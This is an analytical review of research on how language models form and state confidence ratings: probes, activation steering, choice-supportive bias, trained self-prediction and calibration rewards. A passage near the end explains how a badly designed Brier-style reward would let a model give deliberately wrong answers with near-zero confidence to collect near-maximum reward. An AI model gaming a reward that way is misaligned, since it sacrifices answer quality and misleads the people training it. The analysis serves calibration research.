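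Both patterns appeared in nearly every combination of model and task. They also appeared when Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B judged which of two cities has more people, the task closest to SimpleQA. In counting and searching for objects in blurred scenes, the difference still predicted correctness, but it didn't shrink on errors as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the difference represents in those tasks, because they don't know how blur should affect the evidence. There is therefore good evidence for using token probability as a stand-in on simple choices, but its use on MMLU-Pro is untested.

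In the contrast task, Qwen 2.5 7B could also withhold its answers, and was told to do so unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of them. Of the answers it gave, 99.95% were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. The logit difference predicted whether it withheld an answer with an AUROC of 0.84, somewhat better than the image's contrast did (0.80).

This policy is near-optimal, as Kumaran and colleagues call it, only in its choice of which answers to keep, given how few it kept. Of the answers it withheld, 91.2% were correct, far above the 60% cut-off in the instruction. The policy matched a simple threshold on the logit difference in 91.6% of trials, but two unrelated policies that each withhold 87.7% of answers would match in about 78%. So the evidence behind an answer clearly affects whether the model withholds it in this task, but the model's cut-off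 is much stricter than the one it was told to use.

Token probability is a much poorer stand-in in reasoning models, because the answer token is nearly certain once the model has chosen an answer in its reasoning. So for SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked for the current answer there. On the hard SuperGPQA questions, this measure scored close to chance for Gemini 3 Flash (0.52), and reading the probabilities after the complete reasoning raised the score only to 0.58. Humanity's Last Exam has no answer options, so Kumaran used a single score computed from the probabilities of the generated text.

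Token probabilities were available for seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of those the ratings predicted correctness better than the token probabilities did. Subtracting token probability can't remove evidence that it doesn't contain, so Kumaran also subtracted correctness itself, coded as right or wrong. The remainder kept a median of 87% of the ratings' power to predict abstention, with a range from 36% to 98%. But this subtraction makes the remainder uncorrelated with correctness, whatever the ratings originally contained. The results for the reasoning models therefore confirm that ratings help predict decisions even after accounting for whether the answer is right, but they don't test whether the extra part is free of evidence about the answer.

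Kumaran also compared how much of the variation in the ratings was associated with the decision and how much with correctness. According to the main text, the decision had the larger effect in 14 of the 16 combinations, with a median effect size of 0.25. The study's table gives 13 of 16 and a median of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for correctness. Both sets of figures show a larger effect for the decision, but the table shows a smaller difference than the main text suggests.

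### The later decision in Gemma 4's activity

Kumaran next looked for the decision inside Gemma 4. The study records activity at the token just after the model's answer, before the prompt that offers the choice appears. This position comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), in which the same group used steering to find where ratings form.

Using 2,000 SimpleQA questions, Kumaran trained one set of linear probes on the model's activations to predict whether its answer was right, and another to predict whether it would later withhold that answer. The probe for the decision to withhold reached an AUROC of about 0.94 at layer 38, while the probe for correctness levelled off at about 0.66. All three confidence measures together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that was missing from both the ratings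 and the token probabilities. The activations predicted correctness no better than those measures did. Gemma 3 gave similar results, with 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

These two numbers have different upper limits. Gemma 4 decided without random sampling, so its decision depended entirely on the text it received, and it had already processed most of that text when Kumaran recorded the activity. Whether the answer is right depends on facts the model may never have learned. The decision should therefore be easier to predict with a probe than correctness, even if the model judges correctness as well as it can.

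The two probes use almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). This is also less striking than it sounds, because Gemma 4's decisions to withhold answers were almost unrelated to correctness. It withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, so even a perfect predictor of those decisions would have an AUROC of only 0.51 for correctness. Unrelated directions also tend to be nearly perpendicular when the activity consists of thousands of numbers.

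Before Gemma 4 had seen any prompt about abstaining, its activity already fell into two fairly distinct groups along the decision probe's direction. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. Training a probe to separate two groups will produce some separation, but it wouldn't carry over to new questions unless the activity differed between the groups.

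Kumaran argues that this information emerges after the model has answered, because a probe at the end of the question predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. But the model hadn't seen the answer options at that point either, and reading four plausible options might produce part of the signal. A probe placed after the options but before the answer would separate the two explanations.

### Steering Gemma 4's decisions

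To test whether activity linked to the ratings affects the decision, Kumaran used activation steering. One direction was the average activity for 100 highly rated answers minus the average for 100 answers with low ratings. A second direction came from answers with high and low token probabilities in the same way. The two overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, so Kumaran removed the shared part from the first:

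rating-only direction = v − (v · u)u,

where v is the rating direction and u is the token-probability direction scaled to length 1.

Kumaran added or subtracted this direction while Gemma 4 chose between committing and abstaining on 200 other questions. Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate. Steering towards high confidence lowered it by a smaller amount, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained without steering. The part of the token-probability direction that wasn't shared with the ratings also changed how often the model abstained.

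The direction in this experiment is less likely to encode a preference for a particular reply, because it came from activity recorded before the model had seen the choice. In the earlier steering in Gemma 3, the direction might have represented little more than choosing option 5. The steering here was stronger, at 12% of the usual size of the activity compared with at most 6% before, because Kumaran chose the smallest strength that had a reliable effect. The study describes no comparison with random directions of the same size, which would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model's activity in any direction.

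Kumaran didn't repeat the test in Gemma 3 because the rating and token-probability directions in that model had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, too close to separate. The only causal evidence for a part specific to the ratings comes from one model on one set of questions, so it may not generalise.

### Evidence from other groups

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the June study. The closest independent evidence covers only whether stated confidence is separate from correctness. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes on small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in how often the model got a question right and up to 85% of the variance in its stated confidence. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

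The similarity changed a good deal with the method. When Miao and Ungar instead computed each direction by subtracting the average activity of one group from that of another, the similarity reached +0.26 for a prompt that asked only for confidence and fell to −0.63 for one that asked the model to solve the problem and rate itself in the same reply. Their results support the idea that a model can hold information about its accuracy that it doesn't use in its ratings. They don't show that the ratings reflect readiness to commit, because the experiments didn't include a decision to commit or abstain.

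Two other papers report that models often act against their stated confidence. The results in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* are compatible with Kumaran's, because AUROC measures only the order of the ratings. A model can withhold its lowest-rated answers and still answer far too many questions.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the view that stated confidence reflects a general readiness to commit. The models it tested often bet in the opposite direction to their elicited confidence. They failed to use a search tool when their confidence was low, and they defended low-confidence answers against a user's challenge while giving up high-confidence ones. If the view were right, stated confidence should predict bets and replies to a challenge as well as abstention. Kumaran tested only abstention, with a prompt very similar to the one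 that asked for the rating.

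## How does a model produce the probability it states?

When a model writes "95", it picks the digits from its next-token probabilities, as it does with any other text. It is less obvious what makes "95" more probable than "60". There are four main accounts:

- The model repeats wording it learned from text. The rating should then depend heavily on how the prompt is phrased, and only loosely on whether this particular answer is right.
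- The model reads out its token probabilities. The probability it gave the answer should then predict the rating well, and changing the activity that produced the answer should change the rating.
- The model reports how consistently it would give the same answer. An error that it would repeat every time should then get a high rating.
- The model evaluates the finished answer separately. The rating should then depend on activity that comes after the answer, and should contain information that the token probabilities lack. Such an evaluation could also catch an error that the model has just made.

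Token probability and consistency are nearly the same in a multiple-choice test. A model that gives option B a probability of 80% will pick B in about 80% of random samples. The two measures differ in free text, because a model can word one answer in several ways. They also differ after long reasoning, because the final token is nearly certain but another attempt might end differently.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to its answer. This is compatible with a separate evaluation, in which the model might be assessing whether to stand by the answer as well as whether it is right.

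### Does the evaluation exist before anyone asks for it?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* has the most direct evidence on where a rating forms. Its main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, a request to choose one of the ten labelled classes without reasoning, and finally "Confidence:". Gemma's ratings were fairly informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

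A model's activity at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so at the line break after the answer, Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If activity at the line break affects the rating, some evaluation of the answer must exist by then. The paper calls this cached retrieval. The alternative, just-in-time computation, is that Gemma evaluates the answer only at the final colon, just before it writes the rating.

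The researchers changed Gemma's activity at both places in four ways.

| Intervention | What the researchers did | Effect at the line break | Effect at the final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added or subtracted the difference between highly rated and low-rated answers | Ratings rose or fell, most at layers 21–25 | Ratings rose or fell, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Blotted out the answer, then restored normal activity in one place | Recovered 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | Recovered nearly all of it in late layers |
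| Noising | Replaced the activity with an average over 100 other trials | Partly disrupted the ratings, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupted them, from layer 30 |
| Swapping | Inserted the activity from a different question | Moved the rating towards that question's rating, most at layer 26 | Did the same at later layers |

None of these changes had much effect at the token right after the line break, which served as a control. The effects at the line break appeared in earlier layers than those at the colon, as expected under cached retrieval.

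Patching tests whether activity in one place is enough to produce the rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which made Gemma's rating fall to the lowest class, and then restored the line break alone. This recovered 24% of the drop, so a rating that had fallen from 95% to 5% would return to about 27%. The line break therefore holds part of the information, and the rest must travel by other routes. Restoring the colon brought a near-complete recovery, which is unsurprising because Gemma computes the rating from the activity there.

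Swapping activity at the line break between questions gives the best evidence that this activity holds more than general information about the text. Activity from a low-rated question lowered the rating of a highly rated answer, and activity from a highly rated question raised a low one. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so disruption alone doesn't explain the change. However, the activity may not represent confidence itself. Highly rated questions may have other things in common, such as familiar names, and swapping a signal for familiarity would change the ratings in the same way.

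### Tracing the rating from the answer to the colon

Using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the researchers also blocked attention, the mechanism by which activity at one token draws on earlier tokens. Stopping the colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking the control token did. Stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Stopping the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22–28. These results suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

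In the longer prompt with ten classes, blocking the direct route from the line break to the colon had no effect. But blocking the routes from the line break to all later tokens changed 20% of ratings, so the information probably travels through the instructions in between. The researchers didn't identify the exact route.

These results are good evidence against the view that Gemma begins assessing the answer only at the colon. Whether it forms the evaluation while answering is less certain, because it read its answer in a new prompt instead of writing it. The paper argues that this makes no difference because activity depends only on the preceding text, but the preceding text was different. The new prompt began by introducing an earlier answer, whereas the original prompt began with the instructions for rating confidence. The experiments therefore show that when Gemma reads an answer, it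 evaluates it before being asked to, and that it probably does the same when writing one.

Most of the results also held with a 0–100 scale, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and on mathematics questions. On MMLU, where Gemma rated almost everything highly, swapping produced a trend that wasn't statistically significant. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, patching and swapping worked at the line break but noising did not. Its reasoning text also contained information about the later rating, with more towards the end, so the model could produce the rating without the information at the line break.

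### How much comes from token probabilities?

Steering, patching or adding noise to Gemma's activations just before its answer had no detectable effect on its confidence rating. If the rating were a readout of the probabilities that produced the answer, it should have changed.

The researchers then summarised the answer's token log-probabilities in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Activity at the line break explained another 38%. That probe had an advantage because it used thousands of activity values rather than six numbers, but a simpler comparison also suggests that Gemma evaluates its answers separately from the token probabilities. Gemma's ratings of the same answers under the earlier prompt explained 40% of the variance in the later ratings. Most of what was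 stable across the two prompts was therefore missing from the token probabilities.

The additional information didn't make the ratings more accurate. The mean log-probability predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the ratings' 0.71. The paper describes Gemma's evaluation as richer than token probability, which is true in the sense that it contains other information, some of which may be unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

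*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. A model that evaluates its answers separately could still produce this result if its evaluation favoured answers that sound plausible.

Another possibility is that the model has useful information but fails to reflect it in its rating. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls this a readout failure. It cites earlier work by Cacioli in which linear probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where stated confidence separated them at close to chance level.

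### Why its own answer may look better to a model

Most of these experiments show the model its earlier answer before asking for a rating. *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) found that this can change the rating, because choosing an answer makes models more confident in it. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias.

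This bias is hard to isolate in people because they remember what they chose. A language model's only record of an earlier judgement is the text in its prompt, so researchers can leave the judgement out when they ask for the model's confidence. The study's preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this method to test Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

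The other bias appears when a model receives advice. The models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 70% confident in one of two answers, and an independent adviser is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement should raise the model's confidence to

0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 84%,

and disagreement should lower it to

0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 50%.

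These steps are equal in size and opposite in direction when measured in log-odds. A model that dropped to 30% after the disagreement would have moved twice as far as it should. The same model can therefore be overconfident until someone disagrees with it and underconfident afterwards.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) isolates the effect of authorship by comparing a model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in an identical answer from the user. Across six open models, three benchmarks and three ways of measuring confidence, models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%, without further training.

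If a model's confidence rating for an answer changes when the prompt attributes the answer to a user instead of the model, the rating can't be a simple readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. Those probabilities are the same whoever the prompt names as the author. One likely reason for the change is that models train on conversations in which speakers usually stand by what they have said, so a model continuing such a text would defend its own answer more readily than a user's.

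This may also affect the comparison between stated confidence and token probability. In the four-phase experiment, Kumaran and colleagues labelled the answer "Your previous answer" in the rating prompt, but took the token probabilities from the moment before the model had chosen. Adding the same amount to every rating would harm only calibration if the scale had no upper limit, but ratings can't go above the "Almost certain" class. If a right answer would otherwise get 85% and a wrong one 65%, a boost of 30 points puts both in that class, and the rating no longer distinguishes them. No experiment has measured how much of the difference in AUROC comes from this effect.

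### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model can also learn to predict its accuracy before it answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to do this on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, then examined what the models had learned. Most had 3 to 9 billion parameters.

The training target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, which the researchers call its accuracy. They compared the trained predictions with this accuracy and with the model's consistency, defined as

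consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

M is the number of options, pⱼ is the probability of option j, and H is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of the training questions. The increase is hard to attribute to training alone, because the researchers read the trained models' predictions from a linear probe on the final layer instead of from stated percentages. They trained this probe together with small adjustments to the model. The untrained models also received plain text without examples or the usual chat format, which may have made their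 stated percentages worse.

Whether the predictions tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how similar the test questions were to the training data. The table gives the predictions' correlation with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency, so a negative number means they tracked consistency more closely.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
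|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A type of arithmetic left out of training | +0.27 |
| Science or medicine | Topics left out of the same set | −0.12 |
| Arithmetic | Science or medicine | −0.14 |

The arithmetic test was close to the training data. It consisted of multiplications by a single digit, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and easy additions. The medical test covered eyes, skin and physiology, none of which were training topics. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84) on the arithmetic test, but more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on the medical test.

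The same pattern held for individual questions. The further a question was from the nearest training questions, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). On science and medicine, the models learned to track consistency early in training and only later learned their accuracy on particular training questions.

Yax and colleagues compare a model that tracks its own accuracy to an outside observer, who could learn the same things by watching the model's results. If the model usually gets long multiplications wrong, it can learn to predict a low score for them, but this doesn't help it predict its score on questions about eye diseases. The model can use consistency for any question, because consistency depends only on its own answer probabilities.

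A model computes those probabilities in its final layer, so the probe might have picked them up there. To check, the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through the model. The predictions became less accurate overall (0.55 instead of 0.73), but they still followed consistency on science and medicine. In arithmetic, they no longer followed accuracy much more closely than consistency.

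### A model that is consistently wrong

Consistent answers are not a reliable sign of correctness when a model has learned something false. Suppose a model answers three questions with four options each. It knows the answer to one, is unsure about another, and has learned a common misconception about the third, so it may consistently choose the same wrong option for that question.

| Question | Probabilities of the four options | Probability of the right option | Consistency | Expected accuracy, Σ pⱼ² |
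|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 94%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 94% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Misconception | 94%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 2% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Unsure | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The model would give the same wrong answer to the misconception question nine or ten times out of ten. Its probabilities for that question have the same shape as its probabilities for the question it knows. Any report that depends only on that shape must give both answers the same confidence, even though the model is more likely to be right on the question it is unsure about than on the misconception question.

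The last column shows why training for accuracy can still lead a model to report its consistency. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, option j is right with probability pⱼ, and when it is right, the model's accuracy, as Yax and colleagues define it, is also pⱼ. Its expected accuracy is therefore the sum of the squared probabilities, which rises and falls with consistency. This is the best prediction for a model that knows only its own probabilities. With four options, it can't be below 25%. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions.

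Models do sometimes repeat the same wrong answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three more answers to each. One model got nine questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer every time on four of them. The other got eight wrong and did so on two.

In that study, stated confidence still identified errors much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790. This suggests the models' ratings reflected something besides consistency. The evidence is thin, because the models made only 17 errors in total and three extra answers give a coarse measure of agreement. But stated confidence also did better for most models in the larger comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*.

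### What the training text contributes

Xiong and colleagues offered an early explanation for why models prefer round numbers, suggesting that they copy the way people write about confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o changed their stated confidence to fit stereotypes when told to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models may have learned to associate certain kinds of people with confident language, which would explain this.

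In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for such influences in the training data. They used OLMo and Llama models with public training data and about 4,800 questions. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the number the model gave.

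They estimated each text's influence by comparing two gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training on a piece of text would change the model. If a training text and the model's confidence statement have similar gradients, training on that text probably made the statement more likely. The researchers then compared every text about the content with every text about confidence and computed

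ratio = comparisons won by content texts / comparisons won by confidence texts.

Content texts won about 59% of the comparisons for OLMo 2 7B (a ratio of 1.42) and about 44% for OLMo 2 13B (a ratio of 0.78). Xia and colleagues conclude that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. When the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed (1.41 and 0.75). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the ratio mainly reflects the question, answer and prompt, and reveals little about why the model chose one number over another. The two ways of summarising the scores for OLMo 2 13B also give conflicting results, since content texts had the higher average influence. Removing the texts and retraining the model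 would be a better test but very expensive.

Stated confidence depends somewhat on irrelevant wording. When Meyer and colleagues used different but equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the ratings changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 80%. Changes of this size are compatible with the model evaluating the answer and expressing that evaluation slightly differently under each prompt.

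### Post-training changes the scale

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat model, can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares models before and after instruction training and finds that the training itself harms calibration and the chat format makes it worse. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) cites a study by Leng and colleagues in which training on human preferences led models to state high certainty even when they were wrong.

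The direction of post-training's effect varies by property and model. Xia and colleagues found that post-training raised the influence of content texts in some models and lowered it in others.

When developers train the stated probability directly, the reward determines which way it errs. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analysed rewards that depend on the stated confidence c and on whether the answer is right. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

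p × (reward if right) + (1 − p) × (reward if wrong).

The table shows four of their rewards. The last two columns, computed from the formulas, give the expected loss from stating 90% or 50% when the true chance is 70%.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | [5 ln(4c + 1) − 4c] / (5 ln 5 − 4) | [ln(4c + 1) − 4c] / (5 ln 5 − 4) | 0.018 | 0.024 |
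| Brier-1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.130 | 0.047 |

A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so that confidence can drift as other behaviour changes. The other three rewards are all highest on average when the model states the true probability, but they penalize errors differently. Under the hybrid reward, the penalty for overstating confidence by 20 points is nearly three times the penalty for understating it by 20. When Tan and colleagues trained models with these rewards, the models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

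A poorly chosen reward can also make the answers worse. Suppose a model receives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is its stated confidence. It can get very close to the maximum reward of 0 on any question by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence near zero. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of success receives −0.21 on average. Adding a point for each right answer, as Brier-1 does, removes this incentive.

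### Which accounts fit together?

Evidence from Gemma 3 doesn't fit the idea that stated confidence is only a readout of token probabilities. Those probabilities explained little of the model's confidence ratings, and interfering with the activity that produced the probabilities didn't change the ratings. Models also rate identical answers differently depending on who gave them.

Learned wording can't be the whole explanation either. In the swapping experiment, the question, answer and prompt stayed the same, yet the rating changed with the activity at the line break. But learned wording could determine how the model expresses an evaluation, which could explain why it writes 95 much more often than 93. Post-training could then raise or lower the stated numbers without changing the evaluation. Running the same interventions on a model before and after post-training would show whether the training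 changes the activity at the line break or only what the model writes at the colon. The same test could show where personas have their effect, since the Gemma experiments didn't include them.

Consistency may well still be part of what the model evaluates. The six summaries of token probability describe only the answer Gemma gave, and a model can assign a low probability to one wording even when every alternative means the same thing. Gemma's activity after the answer might therefore represent how consistently it would give that answer, which the researchers didn't measure. They could sample ten replies to each question, group them by meaning, and check how much of the 38% disappears once they account for agreement among the replies.

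Even if stated confidence came mostly from consistency with the model's other replies, the effect of authorship would need a separate explanation, because an answer is equally consistent with those replies whether the model or the user gave it. The evidence so far best fits a mixed account, in which the model forms an evaluation after the answer, bases it partly on consistency, favours its own choices, and states the result in numbers that training has made habitual. The detailed evidence for this evaluation comes mainly from one group's work on models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The large models of 2026, whose ratings are often much more informative, may work differently.
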